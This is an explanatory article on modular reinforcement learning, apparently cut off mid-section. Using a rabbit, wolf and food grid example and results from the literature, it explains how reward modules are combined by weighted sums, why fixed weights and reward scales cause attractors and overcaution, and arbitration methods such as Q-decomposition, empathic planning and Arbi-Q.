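# Modular reinforcement learning: combining reward modules by weighted sums, and the limits of fixed weights

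## Decisions with several rewards: the basic model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated animal, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the textbook version, the agent has one reward and therefore one goal. Animals and many machines have several conflicting goals at once. A delivery robot, for example, has to find its addressee, keep clear of people and save enough charge to get home. Modular reinforcement learning treats such an agent as a set of reward modules, each with its own reward function for one objective, such as finding food or avoiding harm. The model multiplies each module's output by a weight and adds the results, and the agent uses the sum to choose its action.

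### A rabbit, a wolf and some food

A small example from *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) introduces the definitions. A rabbit shares a 5-by-5 grid with a wolf and an item of food. At each step the rabbit moves north, south, east or west. When it reaches the food, it eats it, and new food appears in another cell. When the rabbit meets the wolf, the wolf eats it and the rabbit starts again somewhere else, so the task never ends.

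The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the positions of the rabbit, the wolf and the food), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. It is a Markov reward because it doesn't depend on the earlier history either.

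The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Simpkins and Isbell set it to 0.9, so that a meal ten steps later counts for about a third of a meal now. Adding up the discounted rewards from some moment onwards gives the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose the rabbit gets a reward of 1.0 for eating and −0.1 for every step without food. If a step north lets it eat on its third move, the discounted rewards up to the meal add up to −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62. If a step south delays the meal to the fifth move, they add up to about 0.31. North therefore has the higher Q-value when only food is considered.

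An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state. This rests on a classical theorem, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) recall in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, that with a single reward and a discounted return, some best policy chooses actions from the current state alone, without randomising.

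### From several rewards to one number

Simpkins and Isbell give the rabbit two modules. The food module gives a reward of 1.0 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 on every other step, to represent growing hunger. The wolf module gives −1.0 when the rabbit meets the wolf and 0.1 on every other step. Each step therefore produces a vector of two rewards, and each policy has two values, one for food and one for safety.

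Pairs of numbers have no complete order. A bold policy may eat more than a timid one and die more often, and nothing in the two pairs settles which is better. Both may be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy beats them on one objective without losing on the other. Choosing between them takes a scalarisation, a rule that turns several rewards or values into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum:

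R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

Here Rᵢ is the reward function of module i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, which makes the sum a convex combination. The rabbit's rewards combine as follows with three different pairs of weights.

| What happens in the step | Food module | Wolf module | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
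|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither food nor wolf | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rabbit eats | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Rabbit meets wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.82 |

Because the task never ends, adding the same constant to every step's reward would change every policy's value equally, so only differences from an uneventful step affect the choice. With weights of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for the wolf, a meal is worth 0.88 more than an uneventful step and a fatal meeting with the wolf 0.22 less, so one meal makes up for four deaths. With the weights reversed, one death cancels four meals. The weights set the rate of exchange between objectives, but the rate equals their ratio only because each module's reward happens to change by the same amount, 1.1, when its event occurs.

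Scaling the weights so that they add up to one does not change which policy is best. For example, dividing weights of 4 and 1 by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. This divides the combined reward in every state, and therefore the return of every policy, by 5, so the policy with the largest return stays the same. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer has one free number to choose with two modules and n − 1 with n modules.

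A small exception is agents that choose actions at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the Q-values, instead of always taking the best action. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) use such a rule in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes these agents' choices more random, though it doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

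### Why split the problem at all

Instead of training the modules separately, a designer could compute the combined reward at each step and give it to a single learner, but that learner would have to handle many more states. The rabbit, wolf and food can each be in 25 places, so there are 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of all three. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and food, and a wolf module only those of the rabbit and wolf, so each can work with 25² = 625 states.

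Singh and Cohn, in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, measured the difference on an earlier version of the grid. Their predator always heads straight for the agent at half the agent's speed, and the agent moves at random one time in ten instead of following its policy. They counted backups, each of which recalculates one state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Solving each task alone took about 1,000 backups, while solving the joint task took about a million.

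Each further objective widens the gap, because a new module only adds its own computation to the total, whereas a new part of a joint state multiplies the computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* that the computation in one full round of backups grows with the square of the number of states. A second wolf would raise the rabbit's joint problem from 15,625 states to 390,625. The modular rabbit could apply its existing wolf module to each wolf in turn, as Zhang and colleagues do with several identical obstacles.

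That points to another reason for modules, which is reuse. Zhang and colleagues studied 25 people walking through a virtual room in which they had to follow a path, collect targets and avoid obstacles, and the layout changed on every trial. A table of values for one layout would be useless in the next, while a module for "obstacle ahead" still applies. For Simpkins and Isbell the attraction is closer to software engineering: one programmer's wolf module should work in another programmer's rabbit. (It does so under plain addition only if the two programmers' reward scales match.)

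Modules are also easier to inspect than a single learner trained on the summed reward, which does not learn separate values and policies for each task. Rothkopf and Ballard plot, in separate panels, the values and policies that a simulated walker learned for avoiding obstacles, collecting litter and staying on the pavement. Such plots show where the modules favour different movements.

This saving has a drawback, because the food module's 625 states leave out the wolf. Singh and Cohn tried solving the two tasks separately, adding up their values and choosing the action that looked best one step ahead. This needed no further backups but performed well below the optimum.

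### Side by side, or one after another

Modular learning is easy to confuse with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which also divides a large problem into parts. In hierarchical methods, the parts are sub-tasks done one after another. Making tea, for example, breaks down into filling the kettle, boiling the water and pouring it. Singh's *The Efficient Learning of Multiple Task Sequences* studies tasks of this sort, formed by joining simpler tasks end to end.

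The rabbit's objectives have no such order. The modules for avoiding the wolf and finding food both run at every step, and what helps one may hurt the other. In *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his Cambridge thesis, Mark Humphrys describes this case as one where the sub-tasks act in parallel and interrupt one another, and the agent can typically satisfy each only in part. A method's name is an unreliable guide to which kind of problem it suits. The chapter presents Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning, in which a controller learns which module to follow in each state. Lin used it for sub-tasks that together solve one larger task, but Humphrys notes that it applies just as well to modules that merely compete.

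### Three places to combine

The modules share one body, so the agent can take only one action at a time. A component called the arbitrator produces that action, and designs differ in what the modules send to it.

The most direct approach is to combine the rewards. The agent computes their weighted sum at each step, and a single learner learns from that sum. This solves exactly the problem that the weights define, but the learner must again handle all 15,625 states.

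In other designs each module learns its own Q-values, and the arbitrator combines those:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Because a return is a sum, weighting the rewards and then adding them up over time gives the same number as adding up each reward over time and then weighting the totals, as Roijers and colleagues show. For the modules' values, this equality holds under two conditions. First, every Qᵢ must describe the same policy, the one the whole agent follows. The equality fails if, for example, a food module computes its values as if the rabbit will chase food from now on. Second, the modules must share one discount factor. Singh and Cohn state that their joint problem is undefined without it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately give each module its own discount factor, since people may look further ahead in some tasks than in others, and they accept the sum as an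 approximation.

The last option is to combine actions. Each module outputs only the action it ranks highest, and the arbitrator selects one of these, as in Lin's method. The modules' Q-values then need not be comparable, but the arbitrator has no information about how each module rates the other actions. Suppose the food module gives north a Q-value of 1.0, east 0.9 and south 0.1, while the wolf module gives north −0.8, east 0.5 and south 0.6, and west scores badly with both. With a weight of 0.5 on each module, the weighted sums are 0.1 for north, 0.7 for east and 0.35 for south. An arbitrator that adds Q-values therefore sends the rabbit east, which is nearly as good for food as north and nearly as safe as south. An arbitrator that selects between the modules' highest-ranked actions can only choose north or south. Simpkins and Isbell list this as the first limitation of their own method,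 which selects a module.

### Where the model came from

Long before the formal model, researchers in animal behaviour and robotics asked how a creature switches between feeding, fleeing and resting. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing systems often relied on weighted sums whose terms a designer had coded and tuned by hand. He proposed using the numbers that reinforcement learning already produces instead.

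A group at the University of Rochester, including Steven Whitehead and Jonas Karlsson, had begun working on the same question in 1993. Its "greatest mass" strategy adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest total. Its "nearest neighbor" strategy takes the action with the largest Q-value in any single module. In 1997 Karlsson argued that modules reach a decent though imperfect policy faster and with less memory than a single learner. Humphrys agreed, and added that in practice the single learner may not find the best policy either.

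Singh and Cohn, who came from planning theory, wanted the exact optimum. Their method starts from the solutions to the separate tasks. If no reward is negative, the optimal value of the joint task is at most the sum of the separate optimal values. It is at least the largest of them, because the agent could always pursue that task alone. The method gradually tightens these bounds and drops any action whose upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. On the predator grid, it found the optimal policy with a fifth to a quarter of the backups needed to solve the joint task from scratch. However, it still works on joint states, and the number of these states is what makes the calculation long.

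*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) and *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) returned to adding Q-values and changed how the modules learn them.

Most of this early work simply added the modules' outputs, which in effect gave each the same weight and left the balance between objectives to whoever wrote the reward functions. Explicit weights have to come from somewhere. Sometimes they can be market prices. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine whose objectives are quantities of different minerals, weighted by their current prices per kilo. Other outcomes, such as meeting a wolf, have no market price, so their weights need another source.

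The other question is when one constant set of weights is enough. Fixed weights stay the same across states, times and tasks, while situation-dependent weights vary with the state, the history, the task or a user's request. Humphrys objected to fixed weights as early as 1997, writing that a robot-navigation system needed "a weight specific to the state".

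## Adding up the modules' value estimates

An arbitrator that adds Q-values can choose actions as well as a single learner trained on the weighted reward, but it can also leave the agent standing still forever between two rewards. The outcome depends on which future actions are used to compute each module's Q-values.

### When the sum is exact

Take any policy π for the whole rabbit, good or bad. The rabbit takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The Q-value of the weighted reward is the expected discounted total:

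Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E is the average over everything that chance may bring, and s₀ and a₀ are the starting state and action. With two modules, every R in this line equals w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. Collecting each module's terms gives:

Q^π(s, a) = E[w₁(R₁(s₀, a₀) + γR₁(s₁, a₁) + …) + w₂(R₂(s₀, a₀) + γR₂(s₁, a₁) + …)]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a constant can move outside an average. Therefore:

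Q^π(s, a) = w₁Q₁^π(s, a) + w₂Q₂^π(s, a)

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the same steps for an unweighted sum and an agent that moves at random. The steps depend on the two conditions from the previous section. Collecting the terms requires a shared γ, and the last line requires both averages to run over the same future, which means the same policy. The weights must also stay constant, since a weight that changed from step to step could not be moved outside the average.

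The derivation doesn't require π to be a good policy. The equation can be used to evaluate any policy from its parts, but the agent also has to find the best one. The modules therefore have to learn their values while the policy they are evaluating keeps changing.

### Q-decomposition and GM-Sarsa

Two standard learning rules differ in how they treat the next action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes this update, where the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the old estimate:

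Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa drops the maximum and uses the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The name Sarsa comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. For a single learner, the two rules usually give similar results because the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value. This may not hold for a module in a larger agent, because the arbitrator may often take an action that the module ranks low.

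Q-decomposition, the method of Russell and Zimdars, runs Sarsa inside every module. Each step goes as follows.

1. Every module sends the arbitrator its Q-values for all the actions.
2. The arbitrator adds them up and takes the action with the largest total, apart from occasional exploratory moves.
3. The agent acts, and each module receives its own reward.
4. The arbitrator chooses the next action in the same way, and each module updates its estimate using its own Q-value for that action.

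The reason this works becomes visible when the modules' updates are multiplied by their weights and added:

ΣwᵢQᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)ΣwᵢQᵢ(s, a) + α[Σwᵢrᵢ + γΣwᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)]

This is the Sarsa update for the weighted reward. If the modules receive the full state, the weighted sum of their value estimates changes exactly as a single Sarsa learner's table would, given the same starting values and experiences. Sarsa's convergence results therefore apply to the modular agent, and Russell and Zimdars conclude that it reaches a globally optimal policy. They also report that Q-learning modules lead to suboptimal behaviour.

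The rabbit's Q-values from the previous section illustrate the difference. The food module rated north 1.0, east 0.9 and south 0.1, the wolf module rated them −0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the arbitrator, with weights of 0.5, chose east. Suppose the rabbit reached that state by an uneventful step, with rewards of −0.1 for food and 0.1 for safety. Under Sarsa, both modules use their values for east. The food module's new target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71 and the wolf module's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the weighted total is 0.63. Under Q-learning, the food module uses its value for north and the wolf module uses its value for south. The weighted total is then 0.72, although the rabbit cannot go north and south at once.

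Sprague and Ballard published GM-Sarsa(0) in the same year, with the same summation and learning rule. They argued in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* that policies optimised separately may not perform well when merged, so each module should learn in the context of the whole task. They were more interested in approximate solutions than in the exact case. In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, they write the sum with an "approximately equal" sign because each module has its own small description of the state.

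Their example is a simulated pedestrian who chooses every 300 milliseconds whether to turn 15 degrees left or right or go straight on. The obstacle and litter modules each receive only the distance and angle to the nearest object, and the pavement module receives the walker's offset and angle from the centre line. A step without a collision earns 4 units, a step on the pavement 1, and a piece of litter 2. Turning at random earned an average of 4.06 units per step. When all three modules had up-to-date information, choosing actions by the summed Q-values earned 5.037, slightly more than the 5 units for staying on the pavement and hitting nothing. The approximation can therefore work well, though this task is forgiving because the pedestrian walks at a constant speed and cannot get stuck by standing still.

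Modules are harder to reuse when they have learned alongside other modules. A food module that has learned alongside a wolf module has food values for a rabbit that is cautious about wolves. If a programmer moves it to a rabbit without a wolf module, its values describe a policy that the new rabbit doesn't follow. This is a practical problem in Sprague, Ballard and Robinson's *Modeling Embodied Visual Behaviors*, where the pedestrian activates a different set of modules when it crosses the street.

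Both methods also need a separate reward signal for each module. Rothkopf and Ballard studied agents that observe only the total reward. Each module estimates its own share by subtracting the other active modules' current estimates from the total, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the result. They tested this on Singh and Cohn's grid with a pool of 15 food sources and five predators. Three of the food sources and one of the predators were active in each 50-step episode. The estimates approached the true rewards for learning rates between 0.01 and 0.2, but not for 0.5. The method needs the combination of active modules to vary. If the same modules always ran together, one estimate could be too high by a constant and another too low by the same amount, and their sum would still match the total.

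### When every module plans as if it were in charge

A module that runs Q-learning computes the value of its own best policy, as if it will choose all later actions. Adding such values replaces the maximum of a sum with a sum of maxima:

w₁ max Q₁(s′, a′) + w₂ max Q₂(s′, a′) ≥ max [w₁Q₁(s′, a′) + w₂Q₂(s′, a′)]

The left side is never smaller than the right, because no module's value for the arbitrator's chosen action can exceed that module's maximum. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every module with a positive weight. For the rabbit, the left side is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.7.

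*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Russell and Zimdars called this error the "illusion of control" and had their modules learn from the arbitrator's policy to avoid it. The error can also involve shared resources. If two modules' value estimates each assume a trip that uses the same full tank of fuel, their sum counts the tank twice.

Singh and Cohn had used the same inequality safely, since their method used the sum of separate optimal values only as an upper bound. Rothkopf and Ballard describe a special case in which the sum is also exact as an estimate. Each module must have its own actions as well as its own states and rewards, and nothing one module does may affect another. Two robots working in separate rooms would meet these conditions, but a rabbit does not, because its modules share one body.

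The overestimate is larger for actions that lead to states where the modules disagree, which makes those states look better than they are. It would do no harm if it were equally large for every action.

### Attractors

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows with a tiny example that the resulting failure can be complete. An agent can collect goal 1, collect goal 2 or stay put, and collecting either goal ends the episode. The agent has two modules, one for each goal.

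Suppose both goals are worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the modules' values are added without further weights. Collecting a goal scores 1, because one module gets its reward and the other gets nothing. Staying put scores 1.8, because each module contributes 0.9, the value of collecting its own goal on the next step. The agent therefore stays put. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it stays put again and never collects either goal. The true value of this behaviour is 0.

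With rewards r₁ and r₂, staying put scores γ(r₁ + r₂), so the agent is stuck whenever this exceeds the larger reward. If the goals are equal, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5. It can also happen with unequal goals. If they are worth 1 and 0.5, staying put scores 1.35 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is more than the 1 for going to the better goal. Weighting one module much more heavily than the other prevents this. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05 on two goals worth 1 each, staying put scores 0.9 and going to the favoured goal scores 0.95.

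Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical story that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't decide between food and water. Random tie-breaking would save the donkey but not the agent, which ranks doing nothing strictly above pursuing either goal. Removing the "stay" action may not help either, because the agent can wander through a group of similar states without ever collecting a goal.

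Their three-fruit example shows how an attractor arises in ordinary navigation. The agent stands against a wall to the south, with one fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1. If the agent moves north, it can eat the northern fruit on its next move, which contributes γ, but the other two are now three moves away and contribute γ³ each. The total is γ + 2γ³, and it is the same for moving east or west. If the agent bumps into the wall, all three fruits stay two moves away and contribute γ² each, for a total of 3γ².

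At a discount factor γ of 0.9, bumping into the wall scores 2.43 and approaching a fruit scores 2.36, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall indefinitely. The two scores are equal at γ = 0.5, and below that the agent approaches a fruit.

A general bound follows from the same reasoning. Assume that actions have certain outcomes, that the agent can undo every move and that no reward is negative. Group the modules by the action each one likes best, and let V be the combined weighted value of the most valuable group and W that of all the other groups together. Staying put scores γ(V + W). Taking the favourite action of the most valuable group scores at least V + γ²W, because the agent can step back afterwards, so the other modules lose at most two steps. Acting is at least as good as staying if

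V + γ²W ≥ γ(V + W), which simplifies to V ≥ γW.

With |A| actions there are at most |A| − 1 other groups, and none is worth more than V, so W is at most (|A| − 1)V. A discount factor of 1/(|A| − 1) or less therefore rules out attractors. For an agent with four moves, this limit is 1/3. The three-fruit agent has no attractors at discount factors up to 1/2, because no fruit lies to the south and so there are only two other groups.

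The bound guarantees that the agent avoids the trap, but it does so by making the agent almost ignore anything more than a few steps away. At a discount factor of 1/3, a fruit that the agent eats on its sixth move is worth 0.004.

Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors at any discount factor if no action is worse for any module than losing one turn. Their example is scheduling, where each module tracks one job and working on a different job only delays the module's own. Navigation doesn't meet this condition, since a step towards one fruit can be a step away from another.

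### Three assumptions about later actions

Laroche and colleagues compare three policies that a module can evaluate. In *egocentric* planning, each module estimates value as if it will choose the later actions itself. In *agnostic* planning, it treats later actions as random. In *empathic* planning, it uses a prediction of what the arbitrator will choose.

Agnostic planning satisfies the conditions for an exact sum because every module evaluates the same random policy. In the two-goal example, a random agent picks each of the three actions a third of the time. The value V of its position satisfies V = (1 + 1 + 0.9V)/3, which gives V ≈ 0.95. Staying put scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, less than the 1 for collecting a goal, so the agent collects a goal. Under empathic planning, the modules predict that the arbitrator will take a goal next time, so staying put scores 0.9 and the agent again collects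 a goal.

Agnostic planning can make an agent too cautious near danger. On a narrow bridge where one of three possible moves leads over the edge, a random walker has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving five steps. The values along the bridge therefore include a heavy penalty for falls that the real agent would never take, so the agent stays off the bridge. In general, choosing the best action by these values guarantees only a policy at least as good as the random one.

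Empathic planning evaluates the policy the agent follows, apart from exploratory moves. If every module receives the full state, the sum of the modules' values satisfies the same equation as the optimal value of the weighted reward. That equation has only one solution, so the sum equals the optimal value and the agent acts optimally.

Laroche and colleagues tested all three on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and each one except Pac-Boy's starting position has a 50 per cent chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives −10. A game ends after the last fruit is eaten or after 300 steps. The game has about 10²⁸ joint states, but each fruit module has 152, because its state includes only Pac-Boy's position and whether that module's fruit is still there.

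| Planning | Later actions each module assumes | Two goals: stay put | Two goals: collect one | Result on Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric, γ = 0.9 | Its own favourites | 1.8 | 1 | Waits in the centre; barely better than a simple single learner |
| Egocentric, γ = 0.4 | Its own favourites | 0.8 | 1 | Near-optimal |
| Agnostic, γ = 0.9 | Random | 0.86 | 1 | Rarely eats all the fruit |
| Empathic, γ = 0.9 | The arbitrator's | 0.9 | 1 | Near-optimal |

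The egocentric agent with the high discount factor went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. It then dodged the ghost perfectly. Its modules had learned their separate tasks, and the failure came from adding up their value estimates.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 works well in this maze, where short-sightedness does little harm because going to the nearest fruit happens to be a good strategy. The egocentric agent at 0.4 trained slightly faster than the empathic one and finished its games about 20 turns sooner. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to each module's reward, the empathic agent did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance of the egocentric agent's. A fruit that Pac-Boy will eat on its tenth move is worth 0.0003 at a discount factor of 0.4 and 0.39 at 0.9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lower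 of the two levels they used, can hide the smaller value but not the larger.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Wrong values can still be useful if they are much easier to learn than the right ones. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks, on only 1,000 examples each, to predict the value of positions on a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits. The networks learned the egocentric values faster than the optimal ones, although the egocentric values in theory lead to clearly worse play. They learned the egocentric values faster still when they predicted each fruit's value separately.

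The Hybrid Reward Architecture, which van Seijen and colleagues published in 2017, makes this trade-off deliberately. It splits a game's reward into components, trains a separate set of Q-values for each and adds them up. On a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit positions, it learned much better than DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, using the same network. It did best when the Q-values were trained to evaluate the random policy. Those values can be far too low and still rank the directions correctly, because a step towards a fruit makes even a random walk more likely to reach it soon.

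The best-known result was on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The system learned close to 1,800 separate value functions, most of which estimated how soon random movement would reach a particular place in the maze. It multiplied each by the reward for the object currently there, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost, and added the results. Each function covered about a thousand states, while the whole game has about 10⁷⁷. From the standard start, the system scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for the human score and 6,673 for the best machine score published at that time. From random starting positions, the system scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for the human score and 2,251 for the best published machine score.

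It is hard to say how much of this gain came from splitting the reward, because the designers also supplied object positions, a penalty for ghosts and the idea of learning to reach places. The object positions alone don't explain the result, since a standard method that received them scored only 2,423 from the standard start. The other two additions had no such control. A further version reached the maximum score of 999,990, but only by memorising successful sequences of moves in a game that always started the same way.

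The plain sum also failed on Ms. Pac-Man. Scores climbed to about 10,000 and then fell as training continued. With few pellets left, the ghost values outweighed everything else, and the agent was too cautious to finish a level. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the summed values of the point-scoring objects to lie between 0 and 1 and changed the ghost multiplier to −10. This rescaling depends on what is left on the board, so the weights are no longer fixed, and a pellet counts for more near the end of a level.

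### Off-policy learning with consistent values

Sarsa modules have a different, smaller flaw. They learn the values of the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. Next to a cliff, an agent that explores a tenth of the time sometimes steps over the edge, so the values it learns there are too low once it stops exploring.

An off-policy method avoids this by learning the values of one policy while the agent follows another. Q-learning is off-policy, but its maximum causes the illusion of control. The method of Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, changes only which action the maximum picks. It finds the action a⁺ with the largest total Q-value in the next state, and every module then uses its own value for that action:

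Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)]

This rule is empathic planning for modules that see the full state. Earlier work on teams of agents had used it without a clear convergence guarantee. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with a table of values and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the total converges to the optimal Q-values and each module's values converge to that module's true share. The result for individual modules needed a new argument, because a module's share depends on which action is best overall, which can keep changing early in training. Their proof shows that the updates settle into a well-behaved form after finitely many steps.

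The aim of computing each module's share of the value correctly was to explain an agent's decisions. If the agent prefers action a to action b, subtracting each module's value for b from its value for a shows which objectives favoured a and which favoured b. These explanations mislead if the values describe a policy that the agent doesn't follow.

In a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture got stuck in an attractor directly below a treasure worth 15, where it pushed against the wall until the episode ran out. Its gold module gave a high value to every action except the one that took the treasure and ended the episode, as if the agent would go on to fetch gold from among the cliffs. Agents trained with the new method and with a Sarsa version both learned the optimal route. They also landed consistently in a simulated moon landing with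 eight reward components, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture agent got steadily worse.

Separate values also let a user change the agent after training. *Strategy Masking* (2025) hides chosen components from the agent when it acts, to steer it away from behaviour it has learned. This is equivalent to setting a module's weight to zero in the weighted sum. If the remaining values are those of the original policy, their new sum is the value of taking any one action and then following that policy. Always choosing the action with the highest sum does at least as well under the new weights as the original policy, but finding the best policy for those weights takes more learning.

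### Modules that see only part of the state

The optimality results for Q-decomposition, empathic planning and the off-policy rule all apply to modules that receive the full state. Such modules save no memory. Two full-state modules for the rabbit need values for 2 × 15,625 = 31,250 states, twice as many as a single learner. The saving described earlier came from leaving the wolf out of the food module's state, which left that module with 625 states.

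A food module of that size cannot predict what the rabbit will do. Suppose the food is two moves to the east. If the wolf is far away, the rabbit eats on its second move, and a meal worth 1 has a discounted value of 0.9. If the wolf is in between, the rabbit detours and eats on its sixth move, for a value of 0.59. The food module receives the same input in both situations. If they occur equally often, it learns a value of about 0.75, which is too low when the wolf is far away and too high when it is in between.

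This average also shifts during learning. As the modules' values change, the rabbit visits different places and meets the wolf more or less often, which changes the average again. Laroche and colleagues raise this objection to GM-Sarsa, but it also applies to their own empathic planning. Learning is not guaranteed to settle in general, although they found no case in their experiments where it failed to, and their near-optimal Pac-Boy agent used modules of this kind.

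Egocentric and agnostic modules avoid the circularity because they don't need to predict the arbitrator. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that such modules converge if each module's part of the state, together with the action, is enough to predict how that part will change. The original rabbit doesn't quite meet this condition. When the wolf catches it, the rabbit reappears somewhere else, and the food module can't predict the jump from its part of the state. When the condition holds, each module converges to the values of its own assumed policy, so attractors and excessive caution are still possible.

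In some tasks a module can leave out part of the state without losing accuracy, and Russell and Zimdars report cases where much smaller state and action spaces are enough. The parts a module can safely ignore depend on the other modules as well as on its own objective. The wolf's position doesn't directly affect how much a meal is worth, but the food module needs it to predict when the rabbit will eat.

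## Reward scales and the choice between modules

A weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward it multiplies. Suppose a programmer multiplies every reward in the wolf module by 10. The module's Q-values also grow tenfold, so their order stays the same and the module on its own behaves as before. In the weighted sum, however,

w × (10R) = (10w) × R

so the change has the same effect as multiplying the module's weight by 10. A rabbit with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 now acts as if they were 0.5 and 5, or 0.09 and 0.91 once they add up to one.

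Equal weights can therefore let one module determine the choice. In the earlier example, the food module's values were 1.0 for north, 0.9 for east and 0.1 for south, the wolf module's were −0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the rabbit went east as a compromise. If the wolf module's values are ten times larger, the equally weighted sums become −3.5 for north, 2.95 for east and 3.05 for south. The rabbit now goes south, which has the wolf module's highest value but is barely safer than east and much worse for food.

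A mismatch in the other direction can get the rabbit killed. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) puts the rabbit, wolf and food in a row, in that order, and calculates the value of stepping right or left.

| | Right, into the wolf | Left, away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum with the food module's rewards multiplied by 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

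(The dissertation has 0.72 in place of 0.62 because it leaves out the step's reward of −0.1, but the rabbit's choices are the same either way.)

### The tenfold wolf

A programmer who writes all the modules can adjust their reward scales together. Simpkins and Isbell point out that earlier applications of modular reinforcement learning each came from a single team that worked this way. The two researchers aim for composability, which means reusing another programmer's module unchanged, and this rules out adjusting its scale.

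To see what happens without it, they trained the rabbit with GM-Sarsa on its original module rewards, in which a meal and a death change the reward by the same amount. They then repeated the training with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10, as if a different programmer had written that module.

The two agents' rewards were no longer comparable, so Simpkins and Isbell measured performance with a separate score: 1.0 for eating, 0.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for a step with neither. They paused learning a hundred times during each run, each time testing the current policy over 1,000 episodes and averaging the score per step. With the rescaled wolf module, GM-Sarsa settled at a clearly lower score.

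On the original scales, the equally weighted reward is 0.55 for a meal, 0 for an uneventful step and −0.55 for a death. Dividing these values by 1.1 and adding 0.5 gives the score's values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, so GM-Sarsa was already being trained on the score. After the rescaling, one death cancelled ten meals instead of one, and the agent learned to be more cautious than the score rewards. The drop therefore doesn't show that GM-Sarsa learned badly.

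### Arbi-Q

Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, gives one module control at each step instead of adding the modules' values. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner whose actions are choices of module. The arbitrator has its own reward function, for which they used the score, and its own Q-values, Q_A(s, m), for giving control to module m in state s.

1. The arbitrator chooses the module with the highest Q_A in the current state, apart from occasional exploratory choices.
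2. The chosen module picks an action from its own Q-values, using only its own part of the state.
3. The agent takes that action. The arbitrator receives its reward R_A, and each module receives its own reward.
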